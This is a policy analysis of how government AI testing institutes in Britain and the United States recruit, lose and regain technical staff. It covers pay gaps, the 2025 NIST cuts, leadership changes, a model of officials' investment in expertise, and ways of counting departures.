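Security vetting can prevent the institute from hiring some experts even if it offers higher pay and recruits faster. The institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, but Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, but an expert who has spent the past decade at a company in San Francisco may be ineligible for those that do.

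### Whether the gap measures capacity

The pay gap measures one source of the risk that a government will lose its capacity, and it can change a lot while that capacity stays the same. Between the two versions of Anthropic's alignment advert, the top salary rose from £270,000 to £370,000, which widened the largest gap with the institute from £125,000 to £225,000. This did not reduce the expertise of the institute's testers. Their expertise would also stay the same if companies stopped hiring, although the risk of losing it would fall sharply.

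The pay gap affects present capacity through past recruitment. An institute that has been unable to afford senior people for three years will have a younger team, and may have nobody with recent experience of training a frontier model. But one would find that out by looking at the staff, not the pay gap. The gap might explain the shortage, but so might slow hiring, vetting or a lack of interest in living in London.

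To find out how much the pay gap matters, a government should count the people who turn down its offers. Suppose an institute makes 20 offers to junior researchers, of whom 18 accept, and 10 to senior researchers, of whom three accept. If five of the seven senior researchers who refuse do so for better-paid jobs, the institute has a pay problem at senior level and almost none at junior level, and an across-the-board rise would waste most of the money. The institute already has most of this information in its recruitment files. It could add the outside offers that current staff report and the reasons that leavers give, although leavers often soften their reasons.

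## Departures caused by governments' own decisions

Some experts who would have stayed on the same pay leave because their government dismisses them, reorganises their department or changes their institute's purpose. None of these decisions can be predicted from the pay gap. The American centre has been through all three since the start of 2025.

### The American cuts of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. The head of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had stepped down a month earlier, so neither body had a permanent leader (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*).

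Later that month, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, roughly 15% of its staff of about 3,400, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, a programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios reported that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute.

The plan covered employees on probation. New federal employees typically spend their first year on probation, and managers can dismiss them with far less procedure than permanent staff. A government that wants to cut jobs quickly therefore tends to start with them, whatever they work on. The share of staff at risk is roughly

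share on probation = current staff hired in the past year ÷ all current staff

An old agency that stays the same size and replaces 8% of its staff each year has about 8% of them on probation at any time. The US AI Safety Institute was 15 months old, so if it had hired at a steady rate and lost nobody, 80% of its staff would have been on probation. Meyer reported that most were. Britain would also have been exposed to dismissals of probationary staff. On similar assumptions, 56 of the 100 technical staff at the UK institute in August 2025 would have joined within the previous year.

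A cut like this removes good and bad performers alike. Park and Shaw linked job cuts, but not individual dismissals, to worse performance. Dismissing people because they are new is much closer to a job cut, even if each of them gets a separate letter.

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices, according to Axios (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) supports that total. The dismissals were 15% of the planned number and about 2% of NIST's workforce.

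Nobody published a separate count of dismissals at the AI Safety Institute. Of the 73 people dismissed, 31 worked outside the CHIPS offices. The institute can't have lost more than those 31, who could have worked anywhere else in NIST. Axios also reported that the cuts included no technical staff. If this was true of all 73, the institute lost no researchers that day, but Axios may have meant only the CHIPS offices.

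It is unclear why the number fell so far. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's central personnel office lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire people. The ruling didn't cover NIST, but the personnel office responded by telling agencies it was not requiring any dismissals.

In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025), the lawyer Kevin Frazier had warned that the plan would drain the government of AI talent. He compared the roughly 500 people at risk with the 205 who received AI doctorates in 2022, which was misleading because many of the 500 worked on semiconductors. His prediction that AI experts would have second thoughts about joining a government that offered so little job security has held up better. That could happen even if the government never carried out the threat. NIST's probationary staff spent nearly two weeks expecting to lose their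 jobs, and anyone considering an offer from the institute could read about it.

### Paying senior staff to leave

NIST also lost staff from its Computer Security Division, which sets standards for cryptography among other things. The division had 95 federal employees in February 2025. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had lost more than 20% of them by that spring. The government had emailed federal employees an offer to resign, and NIST then offered early retirement and cash payments.

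The division's chief, Matthew Scholl, who had joined in 2004, left in the same round as the leaders of two of its groups and about ten others. One former official called the losses "massive".

Early retirement and probationary dismissals can produce the same turnover rate but very different losses of experience. If 19 of a division's 95 staff leave, turnover is 20%. The division loses 9.5 years of combined tenure if all 19 are recruits with six months' service, but 380 years if they are veterans with 20 years each. An agency that dismisses its newest staff and pays its oldest to retire could lose both its future experts and the people who would have trained them.

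Scholl's deputy took over as the division's acting chief, and the cryptography team lost only one person. Someone familiar with that team said it was still "very solid" and had many outside collaborators. Long service is probably worth more in cryptographic standards than in testing AI models, where methods go out of date faster.

When employees accept a government's offer to leave, personnel statistics usually count their departures as voluntary, even though the government sought them. Even outright layoffs can be hard to count. In October 2025, an official filing put layoffs across the Commerce Department, including NIST, at about 600 since the start of the month. A department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that the number was closer to 440 but couldn't explain the difference. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs.

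### The American centre's new purpose and changing directors

Between those two rounds of cuts, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the centre would still evaluate AI systems, but Lutnick also wanted it to "enhance" American innovation.

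A researcher who joined to look for dangers in AI models might value the job less after such a change, even with the same salary and colleagues. In the earlier inequality, that would lower M, the pay the person would give up to stay in government work. Someone who turned down a company offer in January might accept the same offer in July. There is no public count of how many researchers did so.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, but he held the post for only four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a site covering government technology. If that was the reason, it matters beyond this appointment, because most people who have trained a frontier model did so at a handful of companies, and a government that rejects candidates because of where they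 worked will struggle to find qualified ones.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), but one of its officials told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, instead cited reports that the White House had ousted him. A record of departures would have to classify Fall's as a resignation, a dismissal or the end of a temporary appointment, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

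Arvind Raman became acting director while also heading NIST, a job he had started three weeks earlier. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November, 111 days after Fall's resignation was announced, ABC News reported that the post was still vacant.

The centre may be losing other senior people to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials were reporting informally to the White House.

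The government as a whole would keep the expertise of these three officials, but the centre might not. Much depends on whether they continue to run tests or spend their time advising. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention.

Current staffing is hard to establish. NIST describes the centre's teams as small, with offices in Washington and San Francisco, but gives no headcount. ABC News mentioned departures but did not say how many.

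The centre could still test models during the upheaval. In July 2026, the month Fall resigned, it worked with the UK institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. But the UK institute seems to contribute more to testing American models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and the US centre with none, in the documents they published with recent models. This could be because the US centre's team is weaker or because it shares its findings privately.

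### The British reorganisation

In a gentler reorganisation, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. The UK institute moved to the centre of government, and other parts of the department went to a new business and science department and to the culture department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

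Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months to settle, long enough for three generations of frontier models to appear. That would also be half of a tester's 24-month contract. His estimate may be too pessimistic for the institute, which moved as a unit and didn't have to merge with another team. The move could also help the institute, because a tester with an alarming result now has fewer layers of government between them and the prime minister.

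Most of the changes in leadership have explanations other than the reorganisation. Ilott had left the directorship in August 2025, almost a year earlier. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director the following month, according to Transformer. This was evidently Beaumont. The institute was advertising for a new director in June 2026, a month before the reorganisation, and by the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell held the post jointly. Only the second change of director could have been connected to the new department.

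Jade Leung moved from full-time chief technology officer to vice-chair in September 2026 for personal reasons, and Irving, the chief scientist, left for family reasons. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister in Leung's place, but did not mention a new chief technology officer. The institute has lost two of its most senior technical leaders as full-time staff, but neither departure is good evidence that the reorganisation drove people out.

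There is no sign that the technical staff resigned in large numbers either, but no figures have been published, so a moderate number of resignations could have gone unnoticed.

### Why officials invest in expertise

Dismissals and reorganisations also affect people who stay, because they change how much it is worth learning about the job. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled this in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). They assumed that some expertise is useful mainly in one job. A tester's knowledge of secret weapons research, for example, is worth little to most other employers.

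The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods. Some officials are "zealots", who care about policy, while the rest are "slackers", who care only about pay. Only the official knows which type they are. In the first period:

1. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far the official's choices can depart from a standard policy.
2. The official decides whether to pay a cost, c, to become an expert. An expert can see how circumstances will affect the results of a policy, while anyone else has to guess.
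3. The official makes a policy choice and then decides whether to stay.

An official who wants to stay can do so with probability p. The legislature can then reward an expert with more discretion in the second period. Anyone who leaves earns a higher wage elsewhere, and a new official takes over.

Slackers never become experts. Expertise won't raise their pay outside government, and they leave after the first period for the higher wage. A zealot invests if

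B + p × (G − pay gap) > c

B is what the expertise is worth to the zealot in the first period. G is the value of deciding policy as an experienced official in the second period, compared with leaving it to a successor. This is a rearrangement of Gailmard and Patty's condition. They also assume that B is smaller than c, so nobody would become an expert for the first period alone.

Suppose that learning the job costs a zealot the equivalent of £40,000 in effort, B is £20,000 and the pay gap is £115,000. The result depends on both security and influence:

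| Chance of being able to stay (p) | Value of later influence (G) | Total benefit | Worth learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £150,000 | £51,500 | Yes |
| 50% | £150,000 | £37,500 | No |
| 90% | £130,000 | £33,500 | No |

The pay gap is the same in every row, so a government can lose expertise by making jobs less secure or by ignoring what its experts find, even if no company raises its offers.

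Gailmard and Patty's model has only two possible outcomes. In one, the legislature gives officials no discretion, so nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves. In the other, officials who care about policy ("zealots") become experts and try to stay, in return for influence over policy. A body of neutral experts who carry out whatever politicians want cannot exist in the model, because people with no stake in policy have no reason to become experts.

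Politicians may prefer to do without experts. Keeping zealots, officials who care strongly about policy, requires giving them influence over it. If their views differ too much from the politicians' own, the harm from that influence outweighs the benefit of their expertise.

Less intuitively, experts in the model are also less likely to stay when more potential recruits are zealots, because a leaver can trust a successor to do the work well. Committed staff could therefore be more likely to leave an institute full of people like them.

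### How well the model fits the two countries

The American case fits the model fairly well. The cuts of 2025 and Burns's removal made jobs at the centre look less secure. Its experts also seem to have lost influence. Khanna cited reports that the centre was blocked from publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre also stopped reporting on censorship by Chinese models, although this research was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI plan. A tester who cares about AI risk has less reason to spend months designing a better test if nobody outside government will see the result.

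But a budget of $10 million could explain much of the centre's weakness by itself. Moving three officials to the White House might even give them more influence and leave the testers who stay behind with less. The model has only one official, so it can't capture this difference.

The break with Biden's policies fits the idea that politicians may not want experts whose views differ from theirs. Frazier found cuts to the AI Safety Institute less surprising than the others for this reason. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Trump administration has kept asking the centre to test models.

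Many of the UK institute's specialists are on 24-month contracts, so p looks low, yet they have built new tests and released sophisticated software. The institute's influence may partly explain this. Until September 2026, Leung ran its technical work while advising the prime minister, and according to Transformer, the institute had more influence across government than its American counterpart.

A fixed contract may also be more secure than it looks. An expert who can count on 24 months and needs six to learn the job has 18 months to use that knowledge. Someone in a supposedly permanent American post might learn the same things and lose the job the following week. How long a person can count on staying probably matters more for learning than whether the contract has an end date.

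Another explanation is that much of what AI testers learn is useful elsewhere. Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to expertise that is at least partly specific to the job. The wider labour market already gives people a reason to learn portable skills. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled how agencies can encourage officials to invest in expertise and stay, and found that the right pay and promotion policies are quite different where private employers value that expertise.

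A government that offers too little job security should therefore worry most about whether its staff learn the skills that companies won't pay for, such as working with intelligence agencies or interpreting secret evidence about weapons. Its testers may stay excellent at machine learning but neglect the parts of the job that only a government can do.

Comparing two institutes with different budgets and few published staff figures can't show whether the model is right. A better test would follow one institute over time. If its staff stopped volunteering for classified projects after a round of dismissals but kept learning skills that companies want, that would be good evidence for the model.

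One proposed remedy is to give the US centre a firmer legal basis. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends authorising it to carry out the administration's AI priorities and protecting its mission from political turnover. These two aims could conflict when a new president has different priorities. A law could also keep the centre open without protecting anyone's job, so it would raise p only if it limited dismissals or guaranteed funding for posts.

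### Separate figures for leaders and technical staff

An institute should report the turnover of its leaders separately from that of its technical staff. Suppose it has five leaders and 100 technical staff. If only the five leaders leave in a year, combined turnover is about 5%, which looks excellent. If only ten testers leave, it is about 10%. The combined rate doesn't show whether the institute has lost its leadership or its ability to run tests.

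Recent experience suggests that testing can continue for a while without settled leadership. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos within six days under an interim director, and the US centre assessed Kimi K3 around the time it lost Fall. These are only two examples, and the damage from losing a director may take longer to appear, because directors negotiate budgets, persuade companies to share their models and approve senior appointments. A centre without a permanent director could test current models well but lack the staff to test for a new kind of risk a year later.

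Departures of leaders are better reported with dates than as a percentage, because one departure among five is 20%. The report would list when each person started and left, and how long each post was vacant or had only an acting holder. For the US centre, this would show two directors leaving between April and July 2026, followed by at least 111 days under an acting director.

Chief scientists and chief technology officers belong in both the technical and the leadership figures if they still design or check tests. Without Leung and Irving, the technical figures would hide the loss of two of the institute's most experienced people, and the leadership figures would make the top of the institute look more stable than it was.

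The technical figures should also give the causes of departure. Suppose 20 testers leave, of whom eight resign, six reach the end of their contracts, four transfer within government and two lose their jobs in a cut. Higher pay might have kept some of the eight who resigned. The six whose contracts ended might have stayed if offered an extension at the same salary, and the government could have kept the last two by not cutting their jobs.

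## When departing experts are a loss and when they spread expertise

To judge how much expertise the public loses when experts leave, one has to know where they went and decide whose expertise to count. Their reasons for leaving do not determine the loss. A tester who resigns to join GCHQ still works for the same government, while one whose contract ran out may be at a frontier lab a month later.

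### The institute, the state and the wider field

Suppose 20 people leave an institute with 100 technical staff in one year. Eight join frontier labs, five move to other government agencies, four join non-profits and three go to universities. For any group of organisations,

loss = leavers − leavers who are still inside the group

| Whose expertise | Leavers still inside | Loss | Share of the 100 staff |
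|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| The state's | 5 | 15 | 15% |
| The public-interest field's | 12 | 8 | 8% |

The public-interest field here means government plus the universities and non-profits that study AI safety for the public's benefit.

Each figure matters for a different purpose. A director who has to test a new model right away has 20 fewer people to do it. A minister who wants to set up an AI regulator can still transfer five of them, so the state has lost 15. The eight matter most to somebody who worries that hardly anyone outside the companies understands frontier models.

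Widening the group can only reduce the measured loss, so a government that wants to look good will prefer the widest one. The figure for the widest group is also the least reliable, because it treats everyone in the group as equally useful. One of the five who moved to other agencies might now buy software for the tax authority, and one of the three at universities might have returned to pure mathematics. "The state" also has to mean a particular state. If two of the five had joined Canada's AI institute, Britain would have lost 17 people, though the wider field would still have lost only eight.

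Recruits complicate this further, because they come from somewhere too:

net change = recruits from outside the group − leavers to outside the group

Suppose the institute replaces all 20 leavers, with 12 people from frontier labs, two from other agencies and six from universities and non-profits. Its headcount stays the same, but the state gains three people (18 − 15) and the field gains four (12 − 8). An institute with 20% turnover could therefore be steadily moving experts from companies into public-interest work. If turnover were still 20% but only two recruits came from labs and the other 18 came from universities and non-profits, the field would lose six people a year (2 − 8), and the institute would be training people for industry.

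### Three tests for a single departure

These sums count each person as either in or out. Three questions give a better picture of an individual case:

- **Access:** can the state still call on the person, and for what kind of work?
- **Purpose:** does the new job help the public to understand, test or oversee advanced AI?
- **Return:** is there a realistic way back?

A departure is a loss to the state if it fails the access test and diffusion if it passes the purpose test, so it can be both. For example, a researcher who joins a foreign non-profit and never speaks to a British official again is lost to Britain, but their expertise still does some good. The return test is about how long a loss is likely to last.

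The table applies the tests to five people who left the British or American institute, or gave up a full-time post there. Most of the answers are judgements.

| Leaver | New work | Access | Purpose | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair of the UK institute, part-time fellow at Stanford | Yes, for advice | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Alignment non-profit in Berkeley | Yes, for advice | Yes | Uncertain |
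| David Krueger | University research and advocacy | Informal at most | Partly | Probably |
| Peter Wallich | AI safety non-profit | Informal at most | Yes, by training others | Probably |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Anthropic | Through her employer | No | Doubtful |

Leung is the easiest case. The Cabinet Office announced that she would keep giving strategic advice on AI safety and security, and Burnham described her as continuing her work "in government". But her advice does not replace a full-time chief technology officer, who can settle disagreements between teams as they arise. Her knowledge of the institute's tests will also go out of date unless somebody keeps briefing her.

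Irving stayed on as an adviser too. He announced this in his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), where he also urged experienced researchers to "come and do my job". The arrangement may preserve more of his contribution than it would for most people, because much of his work was already advice. He first concentrated on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but by the end roughly 80% of his technical advising time was spread across most of the institute's research teams. He could do some of that advising from California. For instance, in his first days in government, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments for the 2024 Seoul summit, which an adviser could do by email. The meetings he says he enjoyed most, where lawyers, officials and machine learning experts worked out how the government should deal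 with AI, would be much harder to join from there.

Several of Irving's colleagues left with him for Resolution, the non-profit he co-founded. It lists Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team among its founders and expected more of the team's researchers to join. That team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million funding programme, so the institute lost people who knew which outside researchers were worth backing. The departures look more like a gain for the wider field. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and intends to publish its results openly unless they could be dangerous. Part of its grant will also fund alignment research elsewhere.

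Irving's career since 2023 is a small example of the sum above. He left Google DeepMind for the British government, then left government for a non-profit. Counting only his moves, the institute has as many senior researchers as before he joined, and the public-interest field has one more.

This kind of gain has limits. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It also has a financial reason to recruit quickly, since $52 million of its $160 million grant depends on hiring success and computing needs. If it hires more of the institute's senior staff, the field will have the same number of experts, but the government will have fewer people who can test a model before its release.

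### Academics, trainers and broadcasters

Krueger's departure was closer to the end of a secondment. He spent six months helping to set up the taskforce and then went back to what Hogarth called his work in "academia and advocacy around AI safety". Hogarth announced no continuing role for him, but promised to find other ways of working with Rumman Chowdhury, who stepped back at the same time. As an academic, Krueger can still advise former colleagues informally. His advocacy serves the public differently from testing, since it may persuade people that testing is necessary but doesn't produce test results. It could also make a return slightly awkward if he campaigns against the government's policy.

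Wallich was a senior AI risk adviser at the UK institute. That job probably did not count as technical, so the technical turnover rate would not have included his departure. He now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, where he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a programme that develops AI safety researchers. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he describes training that he and a colleague developed at the UK institute and that has reached over 400 civil servants. The training left some of his knowledge in government, and the fellowship could produce researchers for the government to hire.

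When an adviser leaves government to train fellows, the state's gain depends on where the fellows go. Suppose a fellowship trains 40 people a year. If four of them join public institutes, the state comes out well ahead, with four recruits for one departure. If 30 join frontier labs and none joins a government, the state has lost an adviser and helped the labs it competes with for staff. An institute that wants to count such a departure as spreading expertise should find out where the fellows end up.

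Tom Reed went further from technical work. He mostly worked on pre-deployment testing at the UK institute, then moved to the AI policy think tank GovAI, and now hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours. He has interviewed Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, about what went on there, which spreads knowledge to listeners with no connection to government. But the government has lost a tester, and hosting a podcast won't keep his testing skills current.

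### From the US institute to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly is the hardest of the five to classify. As the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, she oversaw the agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). By the end of 2025 she was working for Anthropic, as Concordia's short biography *Elizabeth Kelly* also records.

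Her new job serves a different public purpose. She leads Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, which covers global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education. According to Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, the team gives partners technical support and free or discounted access to Claude models. In Rwanda, for example, Anthropic has worked with the technology ministry on education and health programmes. Kelly (2025) wrote that she was drawn to the company by the belief that AI would be transformative only if its benefits reached beyond the richest and most technical organisations. She would still count as inside the field under a broad enough definition of the public interest, but she would fail the purpose test because none of this work helps a government find out whether a model is dangerous.

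She also fails most of the access test. American officials can ask Anthropic for a meeting with her, but she would attend as the company's employee. The White House removed Collin Burns from her former directorship in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, so her job there may disqualify her from returning to the post, at least under the current administration.

This loss can't all be blamed on Anthropic's offer. Kelly left two weeks after a change of president, when nobody knew what the institute would become, and she might well have left anyway. The offer's effect depends on what she would otherwise have done, which could have been joining another lab, a university or a law firm. She was also a former White House economic adviser rather than a model tester, so the government lost someone who could negotiate access to the models but kept, for the time being, the people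 who ran the tests.

Named cases like these probably make diffusion look more common than it is. People who start a non-profit write posts explaining why and try to recruit their readers. An engineer who leaves for a frontier lab may only update an online profile, though that departure may be the institute's greatest loss. The five cases are useful for trying out the tests, but they provide very little evidence about what share of leavers goes where.

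### Whether a safety researcher does more good inside a lab

The case of a tester who joined a company's safety team would be harder to judge than Kelly's, since the work might hardly change. A government tester can find a weakness, report it and hope the company fixes it, but someone inside the company may be able to change how the next model is trained. For instance, Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. Few government jobs could affect so many conversations between people and AI.

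People who decided against joining a lab accept part of this argument. Resolution lists advantages of working inside a lab, including access to models, better security and a clearer view of how companies train their systems. Irving, in *Reflections on AISI*, also thinks some research is best done inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to a frontier model's internals.

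When he left DeepMind, he went further, believing that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside the companies and that he was setting it aside to advise on policy. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks the companies' safety teams try only a narrow range of strategies, because of the companies' advantage in one kind of research and some groupthink, and that independent researchers might find the strategies that work. Resolution stayed independent partly for this reason and partly because, if it finds only evidence that alignment is hard, it can say so more loudly from outside.

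Commercial pressure is another reason to doubt how much one official could change. Irving, after eight years in the industry, told TIME in 2024 that companies cannot easily put safety ahead of economic pressures, even if they want to. A well-intentioned recruit from government would have less seniority than he had.

Irving's argument about numbers is probably the strongest on his side. He told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers at companies tend to see their own research agenda as unique, and so think that leaving would mean abandoning it. He suggests they see themselves instead as one of many safety researchers with broad knowledge. If they left, the company would partly make up for their absence, and a government would gain something it lacks.

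A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that doubling the number of safety researchers in a place always adds the same amount of value, so each new person adds less than the last. Then

value of one more researcher ≈ w ÷ n

where n is the number already there and w is the importance of the work that people can do there. Say the labs have 200 safety researchers, the government has 20, and work inside a lab is five times as important.

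One more researcher at a lab: 5 ÷ 200 = 0.025

One more researcher in government: 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05

A tester who moves from the government to a lab therefore removes about twice as much value as they add, even though the lab's work is five times as important. The best split of the 220 people would be about 183 at the labs and 37 in government, so about 17 researchers should move to government. Moving many more would do harm, which matches Irving's view that many, but not all, should leave the companies.

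The numbers are invented, and the result depends on w. With these team sizes, moving to a lab does more good only if lab work is over ten times as important. Someone who thinks a few decisions inside the companies will determine how AI turns out could reasonably believe that. The formula describes an ordinary extra researcher and wouldn't apply to someone who would decide whether a company releases a model.

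The case for staying in government is stronger when we consider who else could fill each job. If the lab's second choice was nearly as good, the official adds little by taking the job. The UK institute finds it hard to hire senior researchers, so it may have nobody to replace one who leaves. Most senior testers' moves to labs are therefore probably a loss to the public, even if their new work is good. This is much less clear for a junior tester whom the institute could replace within a few months, and a few years of learning how companies train frontier models might make them more valuable if they ever came back.

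Irving thinks a safety researcher would do more good in government or at a non-profit than at a company, so his departure is consistent with his advice. None of this is an argument for government over non-profits.

### Knowledge that flows back

People who leave usually stay in touch with some of their old colleagues, and economists have tried to measure what those colleagues learn from them. Patents are useful for this because each one cites earlier inventions, which gives a rough record of who learned from whom.

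In *Gone But Not Forgotten* (2006), Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale studied inventors who had moved to a different city. People in the old city cited the inventor's later patents about 50% more than one would expect if the inventor had never lived there. Friendships and professional contacts presumably explain this, since the inventor no longer lived nearby.

That study measures flows to a place rather than to an employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (2010), by Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf, is closer to the case of an institute because it studies semiconductor companies. After a company lost inventors to another, it became more likely to cite that company's patents. The effect was larger when the two companies were far apart, perhaps because neighbouring companies hear about each other's work anyway.

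Patent citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since lawyers and patent examiners add many of them. Companies may also lose inventors mostly to companies that were already moving in the same technical direction, whose patents they would have started citing anyway. The studies still give good reason to think that former employers learn something from the people who leave.

The effect of a departure also depends on where the expert goes. Deepak Somaya, Ian Williamson and Natalia Lorinkova studied patent attorneys in *Gone but Not Lost* (2008). Law firms tended to gain business when their attorneys left to work for potential clients, and to suffer when attorneys left for rival law firms.

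A frontier lab competes with the institute for staff, but the institute also needs its cooperation, because companies provide their models voluntarily. A former tester who joins a lab might persuade its managers to give the institute three weeks with a new model instead of one, or explain why a strange request from the testers is reasonable. Turnover statistics would not show this benefit. But friendship with a former colleague could also make the institute's remaining staff go easier on the company.

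### Secrecy on both sides

An AI testing institute probably learns much less from its former staff than the patent studies would suggest. Patents are public, so an engineer who hears about a former colleague's invention can read how it works and build on it. The friendship only has to make the engineer aware of the patent. At a frontier lab, the most useful facts are usually unpublished, such as how the company trained its newest model or which of its safeguards recently failed. A former tester who now works there would break their contract by sharing them with the institute.

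Company rules can restrict what even senior people publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage says he left partly to publish more freely, even though he advised the company's executives and board and called the position essentially his dream job. A junior researcher who had just arrived from a government institute would be unlikely to have more freedom than he did.

Government secrecy, by contrast, makes a departure more of a loss. Someone who tested whether models could help with biological weapons can't describe the secret parts of that work to new colleagues, so less expertise spreads. The institute's remaining staff can't tell the leaver about new secret findings either, so the leaver's advice on those subjects gradually becomes useless.

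What an institute can hope to learn from its leavers therefore varies a great deal:

| Destination | What the leaver is likely to learn | What can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency | Secret evidence about threats | Nearly everything, to cleared staff |
| University | New methods and who the best students are | Most of it |
| Non-profit | Independent tests and research | Most of it, except dangerous results |
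| Frontier lab | How companies build the newest models | General skills, published work and formal disclosures |

The institute most needs to know what people learn at frontier labs, but this is what former staff are least likely to tell it. A formal testing agreement can help, because the company can then authorise its employees to answer questions they would have to refuse if a friend asked informally.

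An institute also needs enough experts of its own to make use of work done outside government. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the UK institute sometimes took its own research to another government together with results from independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo. He said officials there paid more attention than they would have if METR and Apollo had approached them directly. The outside expertise was useful in these cases partly because experts inside government could vouch for it. If 12 of an institute's 20 leavers remain in the public-interest field but nobody in government can follow their work, the figure of 12 greatly overstates the expertise the state has kept.

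### Secondments

People on secondment keep their original job and can return to it. The early taskforce used secondments to bring people in, but an institute can also use them to send its own staff out to learn. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart that was meant to allow secondments between them. A British tester could spend a year in Canada and bring back different methods. Because the two countries are close intelligence allies, the tester could probably discuss more of the work than someone returning from a company.

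In the short run, an institute can lose more work from a secondment than from a resignation. Suppose a tester resigns, the post is empty for four months, and the replacement is half as productive as normal for the first six months. The institute loses about seven months of work. If the tester instead goes on a 12-month secondment and nobody covers the post, it loses 12 months. The benefit comes later, when the tester returns with new skills and already knows the old tests. If the host institute sends one of its own testers in exchange for the same year, and that person is also half as productive for the first six months, the loss falls to about three months of work.

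Testers would learn the most from secondments to frontier labs, but these would also cause the most problems. A tester would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, might be unable to use the details after returning, and would be a poor choice to examine that company's next model. The tester would still bring back general experience, because someone who has watched a company train a frontier model will have a better idea of where problems tend to appear, even in a different company's system. As a compromise, an institute could send testers to a lab but assign them only to other companies' models for a year or two after they return. This would be practical for an institute with 100 technical staff but much harder for one with ten.

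In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and eligible non-profits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Agencies can also lend their own staff to these organizations. The Act does not cover ordinary companies, which removes one conflict of interest but also excludes most of the people who have trained a frontier model.

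### Ways back

Experts sometimes reach government indirectly. Paul Christiano left OpenAI for a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of AI safety at the US institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* confirms his appointment. Emmons, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, cited Christiano and Irving as examples of people who had moved successfully from a lab to non-profit or government work. These two cases show that experts who join a lab don't always stay there, but they don't show how many others tried to make the same move.

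Experts who leave the UK institute face several obstacles to returning. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent. This could easily hurt a former tester who reapplies, because the interviewers may know that the applicant designed half of the institute's cyber tests but have little room to consider it in a standard panel.

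Security vetting could be a worse obstacle, because clearance depends partly on recent residence in Britain. A tester who returns after three years at a non-profit in Berkeley might be ready to start immediately but unable to work on secret material for a long time. An institute that values its leavers should ask the vetting authorities, before people go, whether time at an approved organisation abroad could count towards the residence requirement.

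Distance is harder to fix. The UK institute announced a San Francisco office in 2024, which could in principle let staff move to California without resigning. Irving left anyway, though he also wanted to start something new.

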